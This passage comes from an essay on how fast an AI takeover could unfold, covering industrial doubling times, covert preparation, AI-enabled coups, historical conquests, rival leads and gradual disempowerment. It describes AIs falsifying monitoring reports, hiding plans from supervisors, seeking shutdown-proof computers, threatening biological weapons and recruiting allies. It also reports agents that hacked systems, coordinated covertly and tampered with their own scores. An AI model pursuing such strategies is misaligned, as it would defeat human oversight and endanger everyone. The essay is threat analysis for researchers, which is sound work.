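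Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that slow adoption would only delay the explosion. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. Regulation would not easily stop the growth either, because a country that permitted the robots would become much richer than one that banned them. Shulman makes the same argument about regulation in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, citing the United Arab Emirates as a state that has grown by making it easy to build.

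One commenter on Binder's first article thought the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to yearly doublings, because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build many more chip plants to make up for the delay. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that his tables might miss such a bottleneck within a larger industry.

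### Living things that double in days

Living things copy complicated machinery much faster than present industry does. A fruit fly has a brain, sensors, legs and wings, and 80,000 Hours notes that flies can produce another generation in about a week. Shulman takes this as evidence that industrial replication times could fall far below today's. According to an AI-generated abstract of the 2024 interview by Wiblin and Harris, he forecasts output doubling every few months. Forethought's third stage relies on nanotechnology, very small machines that build things within the limits of physics.

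Some people think even Forethought is too cautious. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested growing large amounts of living matter from small, fast-breeding organisms, then reshaping it into bigger biological robots, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. A commenter on Todd's article calculated that small self-copying robots built with ordinary engineering could double in number every five weeks, because most manufacturing processes get faster as the machines get smaller. That estimate assumes clumsy hardware but software as capable as a skilled machinist.

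Biology proves that a doubling time of a week is physically possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon an AI could achieve one. Flies feed on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, and they don't refine metals or manufacture chips. Evolution also took more than three billion years to produce the fly. An AI would have to design something equally good at copying itself and far more useful, so the very short doubling times could begin only after the design work and experiments that Fodor and Kokotajlo disagree about.

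### Ten doublings

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. That is ten years if each doubling takes a year, two and a half years if each takes three months, and ten weeks if each takes a week. The table applies this arithmetic to the estimates above. It also includes an Epoch AI growth model, described by 80,000 Hours, in which the economy grows by 30% a year once general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000.

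| Estimate | What grows | Doubling time | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's growth model | Whole economy | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Denain and Rivière, after a surge in demand | Yearly output of drones, arms and wheeled robots | 10–16 months | 8–13 years |
| Forethought, with present technology | Robot factories | about 1 year | about 10 years |
| Binder, with full reinvestment | Automated economy | 9 months to 1.2 years | 7½–12 years |
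| Shulman, taking "a few months" as three | Whole economy | 3 months | 2½ years |
| Commenter on Todd's article | Small self-copying robots | 5 weeks | about 1 year |
| Fruit flies | Living matter | 1 week | 10 weeks |

Most of the people in the table agree that machines which build machines would multiply, but they disagree about how long each doubling would take. The slower estimates mostly come from industrial records, while the faster ones assume equipment that nobody has built.

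The doubling time would probably also shorten as AI improves the technology. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings take about four and a half years instead of ten. The time saved is smaller at first, when old equipment still does most of the work, and the first three doublings alone take almost two and a half years.

The starting stock can matter just as much. Todd estimates that reaching a billion robots a year would take under five years or 17 years, depending mainly on whether the car industry counts as part of the stock. Binder gives another example, a simple model in which investors build a fully automated economy separate from the existing one. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of national income each year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. The much smaller investment adds only seven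 years because the automated economy soon grows mostly by itself.

For an AI acting in secret, seven years might be far too long. Suppose it controlled a hidden workshop with 100 robots and needed ten million. The number of robots would have to double about 17 times, which would take 17 years if it doubled every year and more than four years if it doubled every three months. If companies already had ten million robots at work and the AI could take control of them, it wouldn't have to build any.

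## Taking control without building new industry

An AI that could direct existing armies, power grids, banks and ministries wouldn't have to build its own, so the length of a takeover would depend on how quickly control of them could pass from people to machines.

Most accounts of such a takeover describe a long period of hidden preparation followed by a short open phase. During the preparation, the AI gains access, money and allies while people still believe they are in charge. The open phase begins when the AI does something nobody could mistake for normal operation, such as ignoring an order to shut down. An estimate that a takeover would take a weekend may cover only the open phase.

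### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagined a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training would therefore pay for

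10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

of work. If the training took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once as soon as it ended. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky chose these figures for a system built around 2036. Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's present chips, 20 million researchers, is much lower but still nine or ten times the size of the US armed forces.

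All these copies would run in data centres that people could switch off or bomb. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", meaning property or computers safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's machines while appearing to do the company's work. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, and companies would keep giving them more jobs to do and more vehicles and drones to run. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid isolated, hopeless revolts but quickly go from "not fighting" to "fighting" once they see a chance of winning together.

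Copying the AIs and coordinating them would be quick. Earning money, buying property and developing weapons would take longer, though Karnofsky gives no figures. The headquarters might also build factories and military robots, which would again mean long manufacturing delays. The AIs could avoid those delays only by disabling or taking over equipment that people had already built.

If human-level AI were kept to a small share of the world's computers, a single escaped AI would take longer to prepare, because it would have to start with a few copies and a few human helpers and rent more computers as it earned money. But it would also have plenty of spare computers to expand into and few other AIs competing for them.

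*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, doubts that hundreds of millions of AIs would sit in one company doing research and then turn on their employer. By then, governments would probably be competing over the technology, and events would be much messier. This is a good reason to distrust any neat timetable, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover, because rival governments would also give the AIs people to bargain with.

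### Control of the computers comes first

Shulman thinks people could lose the decisive contest long before any fighting. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, his 2023 interview with Patel, he points out that people train, monitor and correct AI with software. An AI that secretly gained control of the computers running that software could make every report look reassuring. Its operators would believe their safety methods were working and would keep giving it better hardware.

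The AI could then wait while companies and armies built more data centres, robots and automated weapons for their own reasons, with its help. The wait would last as long as the construction, but the open takeover might take only minutes. Someone would give an order to a largely automated military, the machines wouldn't obey, and people would have nothing left to fight them with.

But if the AI waited, people might discover what it had done or replace it with a newer system that had different goals. Shulman therefore also considers an early attempt, which would depend more on knowledge than equipment. The AI might steal money, hire people who didn't know whom they were working for, offer technology to countries that feared falling behind, or threaten to use biological weapons. Shulman doesn't think stolen billions could buy an army able to fight a large state. The threat of biological weapons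 wouldn't be enough for a takeover by itself, but it might stop governments from destroying the data centres while the AI gained strength.

The AI could also make an ally's existing weapons more effective, mainly by finding and hitting targets better. Shulman mentions the two American wars against Iraq, in which the side with better-guided weapons suffered far fewer losses. In the first war, assembling forces took longer than the fighting. The American-led coalition spent more than five months on it after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, then bombed for over five weeks before a ground war that lasted 100 hours.

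In the second war, American troops reached the centre of Baghdad three weeks after the invasion began in March 2003, then fought insurgents for years. Patel raised similar cases, Vietnam and Afghanistan, as evidence that the side with better technology doesn't always win. Shulman replied that the United States could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but couldn't watch everybody and faced legal and moral limits. An AI could follow people through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. This is a reasonable answer about finding rebels, but the AI would still need police officers or robots to arrest them. If it took over before there were many robots, it would have to rely on the police.

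Shulman also concedes that large data centres are easy to identify, and that the AI would be most vulnerable at the start, when it depended on them completely. He therefore expects a takeover to begin in secret if possible.

### From one company to a government

*Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (El Diario de Sonora, 2026) describes Christiano's "snowball" scenario from the Hinton Lectures, in which AIs take control of one AI company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, until people no longer control anything important. Christiano told a similar story on Patel's podcast a few days later. In the summary in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), billions of AI copies control the internet's infrastructure before they overthrow the US government.

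Christiano thinks all this, including developing the AI, could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months of November 2026. The takeover itself would then have to take less than a year, perhaps much less.

For an AI to gain control that fast, it must already be doing much of the company's work, and the company's security must be poor. Christiano believes that security is poor. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that if a company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system would leak or be stolen. A theft would put copies of the AI outside the company's control without any effort by the AI, which could considerably shorten its preparation.

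Spreading through networks might take an AI days, but winning people over would probably take longer. Christiano said an AI could recruit allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether they were watching a dangerous machine or a government abusing its power. That doubt alone could delay the shutdown, so the AI wouldn't have to persuade them of anything in particular. BetaKit reports that companies and countries that depended on AI would also hesitate to switch it off while their rivals kept theirs running.

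Mowshowitz suspects that many people will doubt that a compromised company would lead to a compromised world. The AIs might get the high scores they wanted and lose interest, or decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice while they could still undo the damage. But even an AI that cared only about its scores would have a reason to stop people from taking them away.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the code-hosting company Hugging Face and, in less than a week, gained control of parts of OpenAI's systems and gave themselves high scores. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided, with no defenders working against them. These cases make it believable that an AI could get through the computer part of a takeover in days, but they don't show how long it would need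 to govern a country. Governing means getting soldiers, judges, tax officials and power-station workers to carry out its orders. As Christiano acknowledges, the July agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome.

### Coups that need fewer people

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or report the plot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group of people could seize power if AI did their work. The AIs might be openly loyal to a head of state or company boss, or have a loyalty hidden from their other users. A few people might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

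Davidson told 80,000 Hours that military coups have historically been common when people could get away with them. If fear of failure helps prevent coups elsewhere, AI could make them more common by removing the need for people who might refuse to take part.

Automating the armed forces and the government would be the slow part of such a coup. It could take years, but it would happen in public, with official approval, and the plotters wouldn't have to pay for it. The automated systems could then change sides almost immediately. A human plotter has to win over officers one by one, whereas a hidden loyalty in a widely used AI model would already be present in every machine that ran it. Plotters could instead gradually weaken courts, elections and the press, as elected leaders in Venezuela and Hungary did over several years. AI might speed up the planning, but the plotters would still have to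 wait for elections and court cases.

A successful coup of this kind isn't an AI takeover in Christiano's sense, because a few people would still make the decisions. But an AI with its own goals could use the same arrangement, with the hidden loyalty directed to itself, and the timing would be much the same.

### How long coups and conquests took

Small groups have taken over much larger societies many times, and the visible seizure of power was often very short.

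| Case | Preparation | Open act | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1974 | Officers organised from September 1973, about 7 months | Less than a day, on 25 April | Rival factions struggled for power for 19 months |
| Spain, 1936 | Generals met to plan the rising in March, about 4 months | A few days from 17 July, with much of the country still holding out | Civil war until April 1939 |
| Mexico, 1519 | Cortés gathered allies from April to November, about 7 months | Took the emperor hostage within days of entering the capital | Lost the capital in 1520 and retook it in August 1521 |
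| Peru, 1532 | Pizarro's expeditions began in 1524, 8 years | Captured the emperor in one afternoon, on 16 November | The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572 |

The Portuguese officers succeeded in a day because they already commanded troops and few people were willing to defend the government. In Spain, many units and police forces stayed loyal to the government, so a rising meant to take days turned into a war of almost three years. The open seizure of power is short when the preparation has gone well. An attempt can also fail quickly. The Soviet officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 gave up after three days.

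Kokotajlo's 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, used the two Spanish conquests and a third case, that of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Afonso took Hormuz in 1507 but soon lost it, captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and regained Hormuz in 1515. In about eight years, with a few thousand men at most, he gained control of much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo argued that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can defeat a far larger society without first matching its wealth or numbers. Smallpox killed a great many people during the conquest of Mexico, but Afonso had no comparable help from disease.

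Shulman noted that most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs were their discontented neighbours, whom the Spanish later subjugated. This part of the comparison applies well to AI, which could offer rival countries an advantage over each other. Each might accept for fear that the other would.

The length of these conquests is a poor guide to how long an AI takeover would take. Cortés and Afonso moved at the speed of ships and marching soldiers, while an AI could negotiate with every government on the same day, so what took them years might take an AI months. But the Aztecs and Incas had never heard of Spain, whereas modern governments have had plenty of warnings about AI. Kokotajlo also picked three men who won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 Spaniards into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The precedents show that a takeover without a large industrial base is possible, but not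 how often an attempt would succeed.

### People as the slow part

Fodor, who doubts that AI could invent new machinery quickly, also argues that manipulating large groups of people is slow and uncertain. Shulman partly agrees. He told Patel that people resist persuasion and that propaganda is not a "magic weapon", though it might make the difference when combined with threats and bribes.

Adolf Hitler's career supports Fodor's point but shows its limits. Hitler joined what became the Nazi party in 1919 and needed more than 13 years to become chancellor, in January 1933. Fifty-two days later, parliament gave his government the power to make laws without it. Winning over millions of people took him far longer than abusing his office. An AI might skip most of the slow work of gaining support if it served people already in office, or if they had already handed it much of their work. Fodor's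 objection therefore counts heavily against a quick takeover by mass persuasion, but much less against one that depends on a few officials.

As long as an AI depended on people for its supplies, they could hurt it by refusing to work. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin in a morning and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers went on strike, officials refused to cooperate, and Kapp gave up after four days. A general strike could similarly cut off an AI's electricity.

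The AI could avoid a strike by hiding that it was in charge, or by using threats. But a threat to kill most of humanity is less believable if carrying it out would soon cut off the AI's own electricity. Shulman says it would need a "seed", a set of machines able to rebuild industry without people. With today's technology the seed would have to be very large, and making a small one would require major inventions. Until the AI had one, people would still have some power to stop it if they discovered the truth and could organise.

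Defenders would have AI too, and could use it to repair weak software and look for suspicious behaviour. Cold Takes argues that this helps only if the defenders' AIs are on their side. If AIs around the world prefer one another's success to ours, a balance of power between companies or countries offers no protection. One of the main uncertainties in the argument is whether systems built by rival developers would cooperate in this way.

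Even a united group of AIs would have to hide its plans from unusually close supervision. Developers continually train AIs to produce work that people rate highly, which can include reports on how to catch an AI conspiracy. Shulman says no human plotters have ever faced anything so difficult. To use invented numbers, if people had a 5% chance of discovering the plot each month, three months of preparation would have an 86% chance of staying secret, and twelve months would have a 54% chance. If trustworthy defensive AI raised the monthly chance of discovery to 20%, those figures would fall to 51% and 7%. The AIs would then have a strong reason to act early, even though that would mean having fewer allies and less control over the equipment they needed.

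## How far behind rivals are and how fast governments respond

An AI that needs twelve months to prepare a takeover would have enough time if its nearest rival is three years behind, but not if the rival will be ready in three months. Its success also depends on whether people notice the first sign of trouble, decide what to do and act in time.

### The gap between first and second

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of takeoff with the usual gap between a leading project and the next one. In Cold War technology races, that gap was typically a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the first American satellite followed Sputnik by four months. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the second project starts its own takeoff. If it lasts decades, several projects will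 probably go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible if it lasts some months.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might win even if takeoff is gradual. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were no match for the iron-hulled steamships of 1860. If technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as those 30 years. Technology companies quite often have leads of that size, and Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project or AI would become able to take over.

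No country managed this during the Industrial Revolution, because the technology spread. Britain tried to keep its machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. Kokotajlo expected a single company to keep secrets better than an economy, and it would need to keep them for only a few years. The leader would use everything its rivals published as well as its own secret discoveries, so it could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined.

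He later decided that this argument had a serious flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose a company is four months ahead when progress becomes ten times as fast as today. If its rival follows exactly the same path four months later, the lead stays at four months by the calendar, but it now contains

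4 months × 10 = 40 months

of progress at today's pace. About 40 months separate GPT-4, released in March 2023, from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. Over roughly that period, according to Chan and colleagues, the AI research tasks that the best systems could complete went from seconds of an expert's work to hours or days.

If nine-tenths of the faster progress comes from discoveries that everybody can use, those discoveries move both companies forward equally. The rival is still about four months of today's progress behind, but at the new pace it can make that up in 12 days. Kokotajlo compares the two companies to cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each car accelerates with its own engine, the second stays three seconds behind, although the distance between them grows. If a strong wind pushes both cars, the distance hardly changes, and the second car covers it in much less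 than three seconds.

So the same initial lead could shrink to 12 days or remain at four months, depending on who speeds up the research and whether they share their advances. A company whose own AIs do most of the research, and which publishes nothing, would keep a lead close to four months. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage.

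Even 40 months of progress is far less than the 30 years in his original argument. A four-month lead would equal 30 years of progress only if progress ran about 90 times as fast. But a much smaller lead could still matter if it included a crucial ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, succeeded in every completed run.

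Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and then win a war easily, but he didn't agree that a company might. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain influence over its government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it, probably after the company's own AIs had taken it over. If he is right, the lead matters less, since an AI that wins over officials may not need better weapons than anyone else.

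Rivals could also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That argument was more persuasive in 2019 than it is now. If the supply of chips for experiments limits progress, as some of the economists' results suggest, several companies could gain a lot by pooling their chips.

### Measuring the gap in 2026

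Outsiders can't compare secret projects, so most measurements compare models that people can use. The usual method is to measure how long ago a closed model first performed as well as a given open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. The difference was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025.

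Estimates of how far rivals lag depend on the tests used. On the results that DeepSeek chose to publish, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the leading American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a gap of about eight months on a wider set of tests, some of them private. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so CAISI's figure is probably a better guide to how a model would handle something new, such as defending a network against an unfamiliar attack.

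Hacking matters more to a takeover than most other skills. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months.

These figures all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. For a takeover, the relevant figure is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July. By the usual, backward-looking method, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But if its developer, Moonshot, kept to its past trend, it would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until late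 December, more than eight months after that model came out.

Moonshot seems to have been somewhat faster than that. On the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated almost equal to Mythos Preview. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, about seven months after Mythos Preview. This is only a rough check on the forecast, because scaling01 used a different index.

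| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Best open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models, general ability | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Best open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
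| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 3 months |

Companies also use their models internally before the public sees them. Anthropic's employees had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. An AI might try to take over during this period of internal use, so comparing release dates could miss the most important part of a company's lead.

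The leader's nearest rival, though, is probably another American company with closed models. scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on almost the same path, which suggests a gap of weeks, not months. The four-month figure is closer to the time an ability takes to spread from a few companies to anyone with enough chips.

Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the Chinese model was about six months behind, a smaller gap than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now". If AI progress doubles in speed, five months of it equal ten months at the old pace, so a gap that shrinks from eight months to five has grown in terms of progress.

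### What closes the gap, and what doesn't

Rivals catch up partly by learning from the leader what works. They read published papers, hire the leader's employees and, if the leader sells access to its model, can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has several times traced large-scale distillation to Chinese laboratories, though nobody outside those laboratories knows how much it helped.

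A rival could catch up faster by stealing the model itself than by stealing documents about it. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a month-old document would be as outdated as a ten-month-old one is now, and human spies couldn't simply work ten times as fast to compensate. A copy of the finished model would contain all the progress up to that point, so the thief would have no gap to close until the leader trained something better.

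Governments and companies can also widen the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that American restrictions on renting chips and new defences against distillation might leave Chinese models nine months behind. A wider gap could help the United States against China, but it would also give an AI that had taken control of an American company more time to act before anyone else had a comparable system.

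A rival with an equally good model is still less powerful if it has fewer chips to run it on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries used the same model for the same kind of work, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. Most people who downloaded Kimi K3 couldn't run it. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended setup of 64 or more AI chips.

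A government whose AI is six months behind the leader's can still have the advantage, because it has police, soldiers and the power to cut off a data centre's electricity. The leader's AI is decisive only if it can overcome these advantages before the government uses them.

### How long governments took to react in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, five months after the breach, the government was still planning new rules.

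About three months passed before officials could begin to decide what to do. If the agent had been preparing something worse, that would have been enough time for many of the steps Shulman and Karnofsky describe, such as stealing money and renting computers. This is one case, and a more damaging attack would probably have attracted attention sooner, but a careful AI would try to avoid such damage until it was ready.

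The United States moved faster once it had decided to act. On 29 September, the leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The first deadline comes 93 days after the signing, which is quick for a government but as long as Raschka's estimate of the gap between the best open and closed models in early December. Fixing any problems would take longer, because an auditor who starts work on 31 December must first find them and persuade somebody that they are serious.

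Software maintainers can respond within days. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks.

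PHP's developers had a procedure for fixing flaws, so they didn't have to debate whether a flaw was bad or who could fix it. Website owners could then install the fix without waiting for a new law. Governments could prepare for AI in a similar way. Chan and colleagues recommend writing emergency plans in advance and agreeing with data-centre operators on how to pause particular AI research. They also suggest using AI to help governments work faster. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a government that starts after the first warning may not have them ready in time.

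### Attack and defence at different speeds

AI would speed up both attack and defence, but not equally in every area. Chan and colleagues argue that defence might keep pace with attack where both are mostly digital. An AI that can find a security flaw in a program can also help fix it, and the fix can reach computers around the world in minutes.

Biological attacks are harder to respond to quickly, because a virus spreads from person to person by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Americans outside the trials couldn't get it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days. To shorten the rest, people would need to build factories and stockpile equipment before an attack.

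Even in software, defenders have to deliver their fixes to users. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the open model GLM 5.3 studied such fixes to find the flaws in the old version. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Writing the fixes faster wouldn't have prevented these attacks, because they relied on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

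The attacks on AISI's test network give some idea of how quickly a company might need to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in its median run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. A security team that checks its alerts every morning could miss the entire shorter attack. But nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that an AI could get past a capable security team. So far, there is better evidence for how fast AI can attack than for how fast AI-assisted defenders can stop it.

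AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A company with early access to the best closed model can use it to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals get a similar open model. Defenders don't get this head start if the closed model is itself the attacker.

### Rival AIs as guards or allies

If several AIs reach a dangerous level at about the same time, they might hold one another back. *Soft-hard takeoff* gives one reading of Christiano's view, in which no single AI would win because the runners-up would have systems almost as capable and could fight back. Chan and colleagues likewise think the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power.

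How well a rival AI could warn of a takeover depends on how far it trails the leader in ability as well as in time. If the leader is four months ahead and progress runs at ten times today's pace, the rival would be roughly like GPT-4 trying to catch GPT-5.6 Sol. If most discoveries are public and the gap is 12 days, the rival would be much closer in ability and might recognise what the leader was doing. Its owners would still have to believe the warning and act on it, so the delays in human institutions would remain.

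A small gap between the leading AI and its rivals is reassuring only if the AIs oppose each other. Karnofsky feared they might join forces, and Kokotajlo imagined the same in the comments on his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Having several advanced systems would then make a takeover quicker, because together they might already run computers at every large AI company and advise governments on both sides of a conflict. No single AI would have to spend months gaining that access.

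There is some evidence that AIs can cooperate even when they are meant to work separately. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. But they all came from one developer and were working on the same kind of task, so we can't infer whether an OpenAI model would help an Anthropic or Chinese one.

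AIs with different goals might prefer a deal to a fight. Each could accept a share of control rather than remain under human supervision, provided it trusted the others to keep their promises. Without that trust, the leading AI would have a reason to act before its rivals caught up, even if it wasn't ready. A 12-day gap would then leave it very little time to prepare, and people might see a clumsy early attempt instead of a well-hidden one.

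## Influence gained over years through ordinary adoption

An AI would not need to prepare in secret if people gave it control because it did the work better than they could. Companies, governments and households might hand over a little more work and a few more decisions every year. Each step would look sensible at the time, and nobody could later say exactly when people lost control. This would still count as a takeover in Christiano's wide sense, because people could no longer take back control.

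### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano gave the best-known early account of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half starts from the point that machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, which suits goals that can be measured quickly. An AI can learn by trial and error how to win people's votes for a candidate, but not whether electing that candidate would lead to the kind of society they want. Police could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, and the easiest way might be to discourage people from reporting them.

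Christiano expected people to correct such failures for a while with better measures and new rules. As the economy grew more complex, they would need AI to design the corrections, and that AI would also pursue measurable goals. Investors would legally own profitable companies but depend on AI advisers to know what the companies were doing. A country that stopped relying on AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

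In the second half of Christiano's account, some AIs seek influence for its own sake. They behave well at first, because being useful is the best way to gain influence. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and these AIs have much less reason to behave well. Christiano thought the collapse would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It might be very quick, so two people could give very different lengths for the same takeover, depending on whether they count the years of adoption before it.

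He set no dates. The pace depends on how widely people use AI, and he thought that a fast enough takeoff would leave no time for wide use and the same failures would happen inside an AI laboratory. In a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP, he described a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People could not reverse this, because they would have nobody else to do the work and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop them.

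### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that works even if no AI wants power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people to function. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed matters more.

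Pay for work makes up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies therefore have to attract workers and then sell things to them. If AI did the work, most households would lose their main income, and companies would have less to gain from giving them what they want.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might be in the same position, and its automated police would not refuse an order to break up a protest. Ideologies have also depended on people, so one that ruined its followers usually died out with them. An ideology that AIs produced and passed on to each other could survive without human followers.

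In business, the pace of adoption depends on how soon AI becomes cheaper than people at each task and on how strong the competition is. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. The change can begin before AI is ready. If students expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, and employers who can't find staff then have more reason to automate.

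Governments have to pass laws and reorganise departments, which usually takes years, though fear of a rival country's automated army could make them hurry. Cultural change can be faster, since anyone with a phone can start talking to an AI companion without asking an employer or a regulator. As more social life runs through AI, people who stay out of it miss more. People learn to protect themselves from a new technology much more slowly, as they did with spam and social media.

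These changes can also reinforce each other. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income. That would keep people fed, but they would depend on the government for money when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another makes people more dependent on the first.

They don't estimate how long all this would take, but a hypothetical example shows how painless it could be. Suppose AI produces 5% of a country's output, and human output grows by 2% a year. If AI output grows by 30% a year, it overtakes human output after about 12 years. If it doubles every year, that takes a little over four years. On the slower path, people would by then be producing about a quarter more than at the start, and many would feel they were doing well.

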